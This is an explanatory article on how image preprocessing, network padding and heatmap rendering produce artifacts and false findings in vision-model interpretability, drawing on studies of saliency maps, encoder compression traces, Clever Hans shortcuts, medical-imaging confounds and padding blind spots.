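# How Preprocessing and Architectural Artifacts Create False Findings in Vision Model Interpretability

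## How an image becomes a heatmap, and where errors enter

Vision model interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks turn images into outputs such as a class label, a measurement or an answer to a question. Much of its evidence consists of heatmaps, also called saliency maps, which are coloured overlays on a photograph. Researchers typically take the bright regions to be the ones that influenced the output. Other work tests what information a network's internal activations contain, or splits those activations into parts that a person can name.

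These methods come after a long series of processing steps, most of which can add patterns of their own. An *artifact* is a pattern in a map, activation or feature that comes from the processing or the network's architecture rather than the image's content. A *false finding* is a claim about what a model uses or represents that rests on an artifact. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly shows what influenced the output.

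We can see where artifacts enter by following one hypothetical photograph. It is a JPEG of a dog on a beach, 3,000 pixels wide and 2,000 high, which a classifier labels "dog".

### From the file to the model's input

A JPEG file stores an image as the strengths of wave patterns, which a decoder turns back into red, green and blue pixel values. Software libraries take different shortcuts in decoding, so the same file can yield slightly different pixels. A program then shrinks the image, computing each new pixel from the old ones by interpolation. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest old pixel, while bilinear interpolation averages the four closest, weighted by distance.

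*SysNoise* (2023) measured how such choices affect accuracy when a model trained with one set of tools is run with another. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scores 76.4% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. It lost about 1.0 point when the decoder changed and 0.75 on average when the resizing method changed (1.7 at worst). These losses are small, but the pixel differences from resizing were often concentrated along the edges and corners of objects, where many heatmaps are also bright.

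The usual preprocessing, which *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) follows, resizes the image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, crops a 224 × 224 square from the centre, and normalises each colour channel using the mean and standard deviation of the training images. The beach photograph becomes 384 × 256, and the crop keeps only 51% of that, removing whatever was near the left and right edges before the network runs. Resizing also changes the size of objects. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) gives the rule that an object r pixels across becomes r × s pixels across, where s is the scaling factor. Here s is 0.128, so a dog 600 pixels long becomes about 77 pixels long.

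An image can be made square by cropping it, squashing it, or using border fill, which adds uniform bars and keeps the proportions. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compared squashing with border fill on the same ultrasound images and the same trained models. With squashing, the mean error was 49 mm and the models under-measured every head. With border fill, the error was 17 mm. The study tested how poorly a hospital-trained model performs on images from a cheap handheld probe, and squashing alone would have made the probe look about three times worse than it was.

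Many recent vision-language models, which answer questions about images, no longer resize every image to a fixed square. The model families in *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, either let the internal grid follow the image's size or cut the image into tiles. This avoids some distortion but creates thresholds where a small change in image size changes the grid or tiling. In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) changed the height or width of images by one pixel. When this changed the grid or tiling, answers flipped between right and wrong 5.6 percentage points more often than when the layout stayed the same.

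A more basic problem is that a person judges a heatmap against the full photograph, while the model received only the array of numbers that preprocessing produced. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, constructed pairs of images that have different correct answers but reach the model as identical arrays. No heatmap could show the difference, because the model's input is the same for both images. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) documents a milder version of this problem. Three of its models shrink every image to 224 or 336 pixels. Blurring or adding noise to the full-size image barely changed how often the image prevailed in their answers, but the same levels applied after the resize cut that rate to about 0.35 at the strongest blur. An experimenter who degraded only the full-size images would have wrongly concluded that image quality does not affect these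 models.

### Inside the network

A convolutional network passes the array through a stack of layers. In each layer, small grids of weights called filters slide across the input. At every stop, the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. Each filter produces one feature map, or channel, which is a grid of activations with one position per image region. The stride is the distance a filter moves between stops, so a stride of 2 halves the width and height. Pooling also shrinks the grid by replacing each small block of values with its maximum or average. A filter would hang over the edge at the image border, so most layers add padding, which has its own side effects (see "Padding inside convolutional networks").

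In ResNet-50, the grid shrinks to 28 × 28, then 14 × 14, then 7 × 7 (see the layer table in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio, 2016). Each cell of the last grid corresponds to a 32-pixel square of the input, or a 250-pixel square of the beach photograph, but its value depends on a much wider area.

The vision transformer introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide. A 224 × 224 pixel input with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and the model adds a position embedding that encodes the patch's location. The model also includes a CLS token, which corresponds to no patch. The classifier uses this token's final vector as a summary of the whole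 image.

Tokens exchange information through self-attention. The model computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It compares one token's query with the keys of all tokens, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to sum the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of each query vector. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

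Each convolutional layer combines information from nearby positions, whereas self-attention lets any patch draw on any other from the first layer onward. By the last layer, the token at the position of the dog's ear can hold information from all over the beach. A heatmap drawn from these tokens therefore makes the information look more local than it is.

### The explanation tools

*Gradient saliency* is the oldest of the main tools. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the class score S near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of S with respect to the pixels. The map's value at pixel (i, j) is the largest absolute derivative over the colour channels c: M(i, j) = max |∂S/∂I(i, j, c)|. A tiny change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot, but removing the whole region might not.

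*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class score y over all Z positions of each map Aₖ, which gives one weight per channel, αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j). The heatmap is ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. Gradient saliency maps tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes, and Grad-CAM maps carry more information about the class. However, Grad-CAM maps have lower resolution, 14 × 14 on the VGG network in the original paper.

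A transformer has no convolutional feature map, so applying Grad-CAM to one requires choosing a substitute, such as the token vectors before or after attention, or the attention weights. Two papers that both report "Grad-CAM on a ViT" may therefore have computed different things. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 175 papers that applied the method to transformers and found that most do not fully describe how they did it.

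An *attention map* needs no gradient. It usually shows the final layer's attention weights between the CLS token and each patch, averaged over the heads and arranged as a grid. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) uses this version. The weights show how the last layer mixes tokens, but they don't measure how much each patch of the photograph influenced the label.

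*Linear probes*, which Alain and Bengio compared to thermometers, produce no picture. Each probe is a simple classifier, softmax(Wh + b), trained on the activations h of one layer to predict some property of the image, without changing the model. A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can extract the property from those activations, but not that the model learned the property or uses it. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

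*Sparse autoencoders* are small networks that rewrite an activation vector x as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) compute the features as f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c) and reconstruct the vector as x̂ = Vf + b, where the matrices W and V and the offsets b and c are learned. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of f, which drives most entries to zero. Researchers then name each feature after the images that activate it most, but these names can easily be wrong. One feature of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, fired on pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. Stevens and colleagues therefore also change a feature's value, run the reconstructed vector through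 the rest of the model and observe the output.

### Enlargement and colour

If the beach photograph went through ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM, the result would be 49 numbers. Overlaying them on the 224 × 224 input means filling 50,176 pixels, so nearly all of what the viewer sees is interpolated. *FOCUS* (2026) describes the standard procedure for attention maps, which is to reshape the values into a grid, enlarge it bilinearly, normalise it and overlay it on the image. Smoother methods can create false peaks. *TAB* (2024) criticises earlier work for enlarging attention maps with cubic interpolation, which put peak values over patches with almost no attention. It uses nearest-neighbour interpolation instead, which looks blocky but reduces this problem. The map can also be misaligned with the image. If someone stretches the map of the cropped square across the whole photograph, a hot spot at the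 crop's left edge lands 625 pixels from where it belongs.

The map's values are then turned into colours. Many maps contain both positive and negative values, and a common first step is to drop the sign. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), for example, takes absolute values and rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. But the sign can hold most of the information. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) randomised the weights in a network's upper layers and recomputed its maps with integrated gradients, a method that sums gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible in absolute values, but when the signs were kept, the correlation with the original map fell to zero.

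Scaling each map to its own maximum causes a different error. A map that peaks at 0.9 and one that peaks at 0.009 come out equally red. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends one scale for a whole set of maps, fixed at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not set it. However, clipping hides differences among the highest values. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) clips at the 99.5th percentile, which gives about the top 250 pixels of a 224×224-pixel map the same colour.

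The palette also matters, though less. Rainbow colours were still the norm for saliency maps in 2025, according to *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025), which used them despite the controversy. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) explains that they are controversial because they mix with the photograph's colours, and because unimportant regions stay visible and attract the eye.

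### Three kinds of error

A strange bright patch on a heatmap can mean three quite different things, and they call for different responses.

A pattern in a heatmap may be an *idle pattern*, one that plays no part in the model's decision. Suppose the heatmap of the beach photograph has a bright spot in the empty sky beside the dog. The 7 × 7 grid has a zero there, and interpolation created the spot. Painting over that piece of sky leaves the score for "dog" at 0.93, so the error is in the heatmap rather than the model.

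Or it may be a *misread pattern*, which the model does compute but the viewer misinterprets. Suppose a transformer stores a summary of the whole image in one patch token from the sky of the same photograph. The attention map is bright at that patch, so the viewer wrongly concludes that the model recognises dogs partly by their outdoor settings. Painting the sky grey changes nothing, but deleting the token's vector inside the network lowers the score. Something similar happens in real models with high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens whose vectors are far longer than the rest (see "High-norm tokens and bright spots in attention maps").

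The remaining possibility is a *processing shortcut*, where the heatmap is right and the model relies on a trace of processing. Suppose all the dog photographs in a training set were wide and had bars added to fill the borders, while the cat photographs were square and did not. The heatmap highlights the bars because the classifier has learned to detect them, and without them it does little better than guess. The false finding is the claim that the model recognises dogs, and a viewer who dismisses the highlighted bars as a glitch might miss the error.

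These can look the same. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using a translucent watermark that, like a processing trace, was not part of the scene. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. In the second set, it therefore carried no information about the class. The networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher dog score than a random cat picture, was 0.92 on similar test data and fell to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. Networks trained on the second set stayed at about 0.89 in every test.

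For all five explanation methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the watermarked area received, while whether the watermark had been associated with one class in training explained at most 3%. Even networks trained without watermarks produced heatmaps that highlighted the watermark, much as a plain edge detector does.

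This bears on one of the field's best-known successes, a 2019 study in which a heatmap exposed a classifier's reliance on a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. Clark and colleagues used the same method with the same settings, and it marked the watermark whether or not the network relied on it. The horse classifier may well have used its watermark, but the heatmap was weaker evidence for that than it seemed. Their experiment used only one task and one type of network, took absolute values throughout, and did not test Grad-CAM. It also doesn't prove that the networks in the second set made no use of the watermark. A network can use a watermark to subtract it from the fur underneath, which would make the bright area a misread pattern. Distinguishing these cases requires intervening on the image or the network's activations.

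## Resizing, compression and added borders as hidden cues

A digital photograph carries traces of the camera that took it and of every program that saved or resized it. People rarely notice them, but networks can detect them, and some outputs depend on them. These traces matter especially for claims about *embeddings*, the vectors networks produce to summarize whole images. Researchers often assume that images with similar embeddings have similar content, but that assumption fails if part of the similarity comes from shared file settings.

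### How shrinking an image creates false patterns

A row of n pixels can show at most n/2 pairs of dark and light stripes, so a program that shrinks an image should first blur away detail too fine for the smaller image to show. Otherwise the fine stripes turn into coarse patterns that were never in the scene, an error called *aliasing*. The blur filter has to widen in proportion to the shrinkage, so a row that shrinks to a quarter of its length needs a filter four times as wide.

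Consider a row of 16 pixels, where 0 is black and 100 is white:

0, 100, 100, 0, 0, 100, 100, 0, 100, 0, 0, 100, 100, 0, 0, 100

Every block of four pixels averages 50, so from a distance the row looks evenly grey. Four methods of shrinking it to four pixels give these results:

| Method | Four remaining pixels |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 100, 100, 0, 0 |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 100, 100, 0, 0 |
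| Bilinear, widened fourfold | 54, 56, 44, 46 |
| Plain average of each block | 50, 50, 50, 50 |

In a single row, fixed-width bilinear interpolation averages only the two pixels nearest the centre of each block. Both are white in the left half and black in the right half, so the result has a sharp edge that the original lacks. The widened version, also called "bilinear", uses up to eight pixels and gives a nearly even grey.

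*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) showed that standard software libraries shrank images differently. PIL, a Python imaging library, widened its filter to suit the shrinking factor, while OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not by default. Versions released since 2021 may behave differently.

Parmar and colleagues measured the consequences with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for image generators. FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the features that a network called Inception-V3 computes for two sets of images, and it is zero when the sets are identical: FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

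"On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation" shrank the same real face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels in several ways and compared each version with the output of PIL's bicubic filter. PIL's bilinear filter gave a distance of 0.64, while the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions gave about 4.3. Those two distances were larger than the 2.98 measured between real faces and artificial ones from the generator StyleGAN2.

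Compression had an even larger effect. Saving 256-pixel faces as JPEGs at quality 75, PIL's default, put them at a distance of 21 from uncompressed copies that looked the same. In another test, lightly compressing the output of a StyleGAN2 model trained on JPEG photographs of churches improved its score from 4.00 to 3.48. The compression traces matched those of the training images better, but the churches were no more realistic.

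These FID figures show that features can shift a great deal when the content stays the same. They don't show how far any single embedding moves, because FID compares whole sets of images using one network's features. Large feature shifts are also compatible with the small accuracy losses in *SysNoise*, because a classifier can keep the right label while its features change.

### Compression and resizing traces in 47 encoders

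Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested for such traces in 47 encoders, networks that turn images into embeddings. Twenty-four were contrastive vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions. Another 11 learned from class labels, and the other 12 were self-supervised, meaning they learned from images alone.

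The team took photographs from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures, and gave each one a randomly chosen setting of one processing parameter. Random assignment meant that the setting had no systematic link to the content. There were four parameters:

- **JPEG compression** had six settings, combining three quality levels (75, 85 and 95) with two ways of storing colour, at full or reduced resolution.
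- **Sharpening** had three. The formula was αI + (1 − α)·blur(I), where I is the image and α was 1, 2 or 4. A value of 1 leaves the image unchanged.
- **Resizing** also had three: the original size, half the width and height, or double.
- **Interpolation** had four (bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos and box), each applied while changing the image's size by up to 20%.

Linear probes were then trained to identify the setting from the embeddings. Probes on some vision-language models identified the JPEG setting about 80% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Probes on supervised ConvNeXt models, a type of convolutional network, also scored well above chance, though the models' training labels had nothing to do with compression. Probes on self-supervised encoders came closest to chance. The images had gone through each encoder's usual preprocessing before they were embedded, so traces of the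 setting had survived it.

To see whether the traces affect anything else, the team also ran a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training images whose embeddings are most similar to a test image's and assigns the most common label among them. It used ten neighbours on ImageNet and one on iNaturalist. The training images followed five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Processing of training images in the test image's class | Processing of all other training images | Effect on accuracy |
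|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | Same as test image | Same as test image | Baseline |
| All-diff | One different setting | The same different setting | Usually slightly lower |
| Uniform | Random | Random | Usually slightly lower |
| Pos-same | Same as test image | Different | Higher in sensitive encoders |
| Neg-same | Different | Same as test image | Much lower in sensitive encoders |

In a simple model of this pattern, sharing a class adds *a* to the similarity of two images, and sharing a compression setting adds *b*. In the all-same arrangement, every training image gets the same *b*, so the ranking does not change. In the neg-same arrangement, images of the right class get only *a* and the others get only *b*, so the wrong ones rank first whenever *b* is larger than *a*. Ramos and colleagues found that processing became the main factor in choosing the neighbours for some vision-language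 encoders, while results for self-supervised encoders barely changed.

Pos-same and neg-same are extreme cases, because each test image needs its own processed training set, so they don't show how much accuracy would drop on an ordinary dataset. But a dataset in which each class came from a different website could resemble pos-same, and its accuracy figures would then overstate how well the encoder recognises content. A benchmark with randomly mixed compression would reveal little of this problem, since accuracy fell so little in the uniform arrangement. High nearest-neighbour accuracy is therefore weak evidence that similarity reflects content alone.

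Some of the differences between training methods are probably due to *augmentation*, which means randomly altering images during training. Self-supervised methods often change colours and blur images heavily, which teaches the encoder to ignore such changes. The team trained a CLIP-style model with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. These alterations greatly reduced both the probes' accuracy on processing settings and the effect of processing on classification. But augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another vision-language model, holds less information about JPEG settings than related models even though it doesn't use heavy augmentation.

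### Camera traces and a corrected experiment

Cameras also leave traces in images, but these are harder to separate from content. Photographers raise the sensor's sensitivity (ISO) at night, so a probe that predicts ISO may be detecting only darkness. Ramos and colleagues collected Flickr photographs with recorded camera settings and limited how many each user could contribute in a month. They also masked 90% of each image to hide most of its content.

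The order of these steps mattered. Suppose a mask covers the central 90% of the area of a 256 × 256 image, leaving a frame about 6 pixels thick. If an encoder's preprocessing then crops the image to 224 × 224, it removes 16 pixels from each side, including the entire frame, and the encoder receives only the mask. Another encoder whose preprocessing resizes the image to 224 × 224 without cropping still receives the frame. A probe would do much better on the second encoder, even if both were equally sensitive to cameras.

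The team later corrected the experiment by making the resize and crop sizes equal and applying the mask after cropping, so every encoder now sees the same share of the photograph. The blog post about the paper still gives the earlier camera results, in which self-supervised encoders scored near chance. Those low scores may partly reflect cropping, so they are not good evidence that these encoders discard camera information. The compression and resizing probes used no mask and don't depend on the correction.

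The team's test on ImageNet-ES, a set of ImageNet pictures that researchers photographed again under controlled camera settings, is further evidence against the near-chance result. With no mask, all three families of encoders identified the aperture, ISO and shutter speed well above chance. The settings covered a wider range than in the Flickr photographs, with ISO values up to 12,800 instead of 3,200, which probably made them easier to tell apart.

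To test whether camera traces interfere with image search, Ramos and colleagues built PairCams, which contains 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same subject from nearly the same angle, with one photograph taken on a modern smartphone and the other on an older digital camera. The encoder was given one photograph and had to find its partner in a collection. Depending on the condition, the other photographs in the collection came from either the same type of camera as the given photograph or the opposite type.

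Encoders did worse when the wrong answers shared the query's camera type, whereas an encoder that responded only to content would do equally well in both conditions. One model's rate of ranking the partner first fell from nearly 100% to about 85%. Vision-language models were again affected most. The drop can't be attributed to a particular trace, because the two kinds of camera differ in lens, sensor, colour processing and compression. But it does show that an encoder can place a photograph of a different subject closer to the query than a near-duplicate from another camera.

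### Border fill and the aeroplane classifier

The traces described so far are nearly invisible, but border fill, unlike the padding inside a network, is easy to see in the model's actual input. The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which also reported the horse classifier's reliance on a watermark. In addition to the heatmap evidence for that reliance, cutting out the watermark weakened the classifier's score for "horse", and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

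The aeroplane case involved a different model, a neural network the team had adapted to the 20 object classes of the PASCAL VOC dataset. Its preprocessing scaled each photograph's longer side to 256 pixels, made the image square by repeating the pixels along its edges, and cropped out the central 227 × 227 pixels. A landscape photograph with 4:3 proportions would be scaled to 256 × 192, then gain 32 rows each at the top and bottom. About 17 rows would remain at each end after the crop, so repeated pixels would make up about 15% of the model's input.

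Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything odd about the borders. They then used SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps automatically. It separated a small cluster of aeroplane pictures whose heatmaps were bright along the top and bottom. Many of these pictures showed planes in a clear sky, so the repeated pixels formed smooth blue bands.

The team tested this explanation by changing the fill. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, followed by bars of a random colour and then sky-blue bars. Mirroring the edge of the picture or cropping the picture to a square also lowered the score.

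These drops alone are not conclusive, because the network was trained on images with repeated pixels and any other fill would be unfamiliar. The pictures without aeroplanes are a better test, because bars of a suitable uniform colour raised their aeroplane scores, which unfamiliarity doesn't easily explain. Bars at the top and bottom had a larger effect than bars at the sides, which matches the heatmaps.

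The heatmaps correctly showed that the model used the borders, a shortcut introduced by processing. Popular retellings can overstate this, though, because according to the paper the model "does not dominantly depend on" the border to recognise aeroplanes. The cue was also partly natural, since a smooth blue area at the top of a picture is often real sky, which the fill extended.

The experiment measured class scores, not embeddings, but the fill can change a score only by changing the network's features. Similar bars could therefore make the features of two unrelated wide photographs more alike. Anyone who groups images by those features should check that the groups don't simply separate wide images from square ones.

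### Hospitals, scanners and X-ray processing

In medical images, traces of processing can correlate with the diagnosis. Hospitals use different equipment and treat different patients, so recognising the hospital helps a model guess the disease. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes models for COVID-19 and pneumonia that learned where a chest X-ray came from instead of learning signs of disease.

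Some of these traces also carry medical information, so removing all of them is not always right. A chest X-ray's *projection* is the direction the beam travels through the body, either front to back or back to front. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, analysed 112,104 chest X-rays and stresses that the choice of projection is closely related to the patient's condition. A model that detects the projection may therefore detect both a technical difference and a sign of how ill the patient is.

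One way to separate these influences is to compare patients in the same circumstances. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) did this for 117 chest X-ray models. It measured the gap between racial groups in false-positive rate, which is the share of patients without a disease whom the model flags as having it. The gap was significant in 114 models when patients were compared within the same hospital, and in 88 when they were also matched by X-ray view and age.

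View and age may therefore explain some of the gap, but finer groups also contain fewer patients, which makes any gap harder to detect. No model showed a significant racial gap in AUROC, but the test could have missed sizeable differences. With all three variables matched, the median gap needed for significance was 0.143.

A more direct method keeps the data and network the same and changes only the preprocessing. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) used it in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* to study why networks can predict a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray. This ability raises the worry that a diagnostic model could use race as a shortcut. The cue is spread across the image. Earlier work that they review predicted race using only the number of pixels at each grey level.

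One study trained the same convolutional network to detect diseases on four versions of the frontal X-rays in MIMIC-CXR. The baseline version left the images unaltered, and the others blacked out everything beyond the lungs and their surroundings, cropped the image to a rectangle around the lungs, or evened out local contrast. The study trained the network five times on each version, then trained a classifier on the frozen features to predict race.

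On new images from MIMIC-CXR, preprocessing barely changed the AUROC for race, which stayed between 0.630 and 0.642. On X-rays from a second dataset, CheXpert, it fell from 0.623 to 0.593 with cropping and to 0.566 with masking. Masking also lowered the AUROC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696, whereas cropping left it almost unchanged at 0.738. Contrast adjustment had no clear effect on either AUROC.

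In Sutariya and Petersen's experiments, cropping made race harder to recover from the model's features in one of two datasets. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning with little loss of diagnostic performance. Recovering race with a probe doesn't show that the diagnosis used it. Earlier studies that they cite found about as much racial information in diagnostic models as in a network trained only on ImageNet, which suggests that medical training added little of it.

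The most direct medical evidence on embedding similarity comes from pathology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten encoders for microscope images of stained tissue by checking whether each image's nearest neighbours shared its cancer type or its medical centre. For nine of the ten, medical centre influenced the 200 nearest neighbours more than cancer type did. Only Virchow2 had a robustness index above one, at 1.2, which means that cancer type outweighed centre among the 50 nearest neighbours. Its predecessor, Virchow, scored 0.93.

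A search for "similar tissue" with most of these encoders would thus tend to return images from the same hospital. Some of that similarity may come from differences between hospitals' patients rather than from scanners and stains. *HERO* (2026) points out that existing tests measure robustness on small tiles cut from a slide, and that the field still lacks tests on whole slides for real clinical predictions across institutions.

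An embedding that contains technical traces can also carry biological information. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) used embeddings from 284 breast cancer patients to predict the activity of several groups of genes. For immune-related genes, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.561 with the measured values. Predictions from technical variables alone had a correlation of −0.003, so the recorded differences in scanning and processing can't explain the result. Predictions from 54 cell-count features reached 0.518, which suggests that much of the useful information in the embedding was information a pathologist could count.

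## Padding inside convolutional networks

Resizing and border fill alter an image before it enters the network. Inside a convolutional network, nearly every layer adds its own border, called padding, which is usually made of zeros. Without padding, each layer of 3 × 3 filters would shrink the feature map by two rows and two columns. But the zeros rarely resemble the values beside them, and the contrast can affect activations in later layers.

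### How the zeros spread inward

A blank wall might produce a row in which every value is 1. If a filter averages three neighbouring values at a time, its output stays at 1 away from the edges. At the edge, it averages one padding zero and two 1s, which gives 0.67. The next layer adds another zero and also averages in the 0.67, so the two positions nearest the edge now differ from 1.

| | Edge | Second position | Third position | Fourth position |
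|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one layer | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After two layers | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| After three layers | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1 |

Each layer of this kind widens the affected zone by one position. Pooling makes each position stand for more pixels, so the zone covers more and more of the image. VGG-16 has 13 padded convolutional layers, and the zeros can influence all but the central four cells of its last feature maps, which are 14 × 14. How strongly they influence a cell depends on the weights. Trained filters have both positive and negative weights, so padding can make an edge brighter or darker.

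### A blind spot in a traffic-light detector

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) traced an object detector's failure to padding in *Mind the Pad*. The detector found a small but visible traffic light in one video frame and missed it in the next, although the light had moved only slightly up or down. The detector used the convolutional network MobileNet to compute features and a method called SSD to score a grid of possible object positions. When the team averaged the 11th layer's feature maps over many road scenes, they found straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes.

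The team then gave the network an input of zeros to remove the scenes altogether. Padding has no effect on this input in the first layer, because it only adds zeros around zeros. But each layer also adds a learned constant, so the first layer's output is usually not zero, and the next layer's zero padding differs from it. The second layer's average map was uniform except for a border one pixel wide. The border thickened in later layers, and from the eighth layer the lines began to move inward. Because the input had no image content, the lines must have come from the network.

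In a band near the top of the 45 × 80 grid, the lines raised the detector's score for "background" and lowered its score for "traffic light". One real scene had a clearly visible light in that band, and the detector gave it a score of 7%, far too low to count as a detection. When the team shifted the scene up or down, the score became high. When they placed a single light at one location after another, the score dropped in the same band.

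*Symmetric padding*, which fills the border with a mirror image of the values next to it, starting with the outermost one, allowed the detector to find lights in the former blind spot. Retraining with symmetric padding raised average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 49.6% to 57.0%. A detection counted as correct if the predicted and true boxes shared at least half of their combined area. Lights near the right and bottom edges remained hard to detect.

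These lines change the detector's output, so anyone who dismissed them as a drawing glitch would miss the cause of the failure. Mistaking them for a horizon would also lead to a misreading of the feature map. The evidence is strong for this detector because the team changed both the light's position and the padding. The effect may be weaker in other tasks, and Alsallakh and colleagues expect ImageNet classification to be less sensitive because its objects mostly lie away from the edges.

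### Uneven padding: 224 versus 225 pixels

A layer with a stride of 2 can use the padding on one side of the image and skip it on the other. Alsallakh and colleagues give the condition for using both sides:

h_in = s(h_out − 1) + k − 2p

Here h_in and h_out are the heights of the layer's input and output, s is the stride, k is the filter's height, and p is the number of rows added on each side. The same condition applies to the width.

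With a 3 × 3 filter, stride 2 and padding 1, an input 224 pixels high has 226 rows after padding. The filter makes 112 stops, and the last one covers rows 223 to 225, so it never reaches the zeros in row 226. The right side of the formula gives 2 × 111 + 3 − 2 = 223, not 224. An input 225 pixels high has 227 rows after padding. The filter makes 113 stops, and the last one covers rows 225 to 227. The formula gives 2 × 112 + 3 − 2 = 225, which matches the input height, so the filter uses the padding equally on both sides.

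The mismatch repeats at each reduction in size. A ResNet with a 224-pixel input produces maps 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells high, and all five steps use only the top and left padding. With a 225-pixel input, the heights are 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, and every step uses the padding equally on all sides. The first ResNet layer has a 7 × 7 filter and padding 3, but k − 2p is still 1, so the arithmetic is the same. Any input size that is one more than a multiple of 32 avoids the mismatch in these networks.

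During training at 224 pixels, the filters cover padding zeros more often at the top and left. Near the layers that shrink the feature map, some of the average filters in ResNets were clearly lopsided. An observer could mistake this for something the network had learned from photographs, such as light usually coming from above. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained the networks on 225-pixel inputs, made by adding one row and one column of constant values on randomly chosen sides. The filters became much more symmetric, even though the added pixels contained nothing from the photograph.

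ImageNet accuracy rose in all five retrained networks, by between 0.30 percentage points in ResNet-101 (77.37% to 77.67%) and 0.61 in MobileNet (68.19% to 68.80%). Evenly applied padding may not account for the whole gain, because the larger input also enlarges the final grid from 7 × 7 to 8 × 8. Input size affected neither the accuracy of VGG networks nor the symmetry of their filters, but this doesn't show which change caused the gains in the other networks. VGG networks shrink their maps with unpadded 2 × 2 pooling, and their final grid is 7 × 7 at both input sizes, so neither explanation predicts a gain for them.

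### Why the edges of a saliency map can be dark

Padding also leaves pixels near the edge with fewer paths to the output. Alsallakh and colleagues counted the paths from each input pixel to the last convolutional layer by setting every weight to 1 and computing the gradient of that layer's summed output. Each path then adds 1 to the gradient at its pixel, so the gradient equals the number of paths.

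In the one-row example above, the filter covers an edge position at two of its stops and an inner position at three. After three layers, the edge position has 13 paths and an inner one has 27. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so a corner pixel has 13 × 13 = 169 paths, or 23% of an inner pixel's 729.

Gradient saliency multiplies the weights along each of the same paths and adds up the products, leaving out any path through an inactive ReLU. A pixel near the edge has fewer terms in this sum, so it will often look darker. Path counts can't correct for this exactly, because real weights differ and their products can cancel out.

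A map with a dark margin may still be faithful, since small changes to that part of the image may have little effect on the score. The false finding would be that the margin is dark because it contains nothing the network could recognise. One way to check is to move the object from the edge to the centre and compute the map again.

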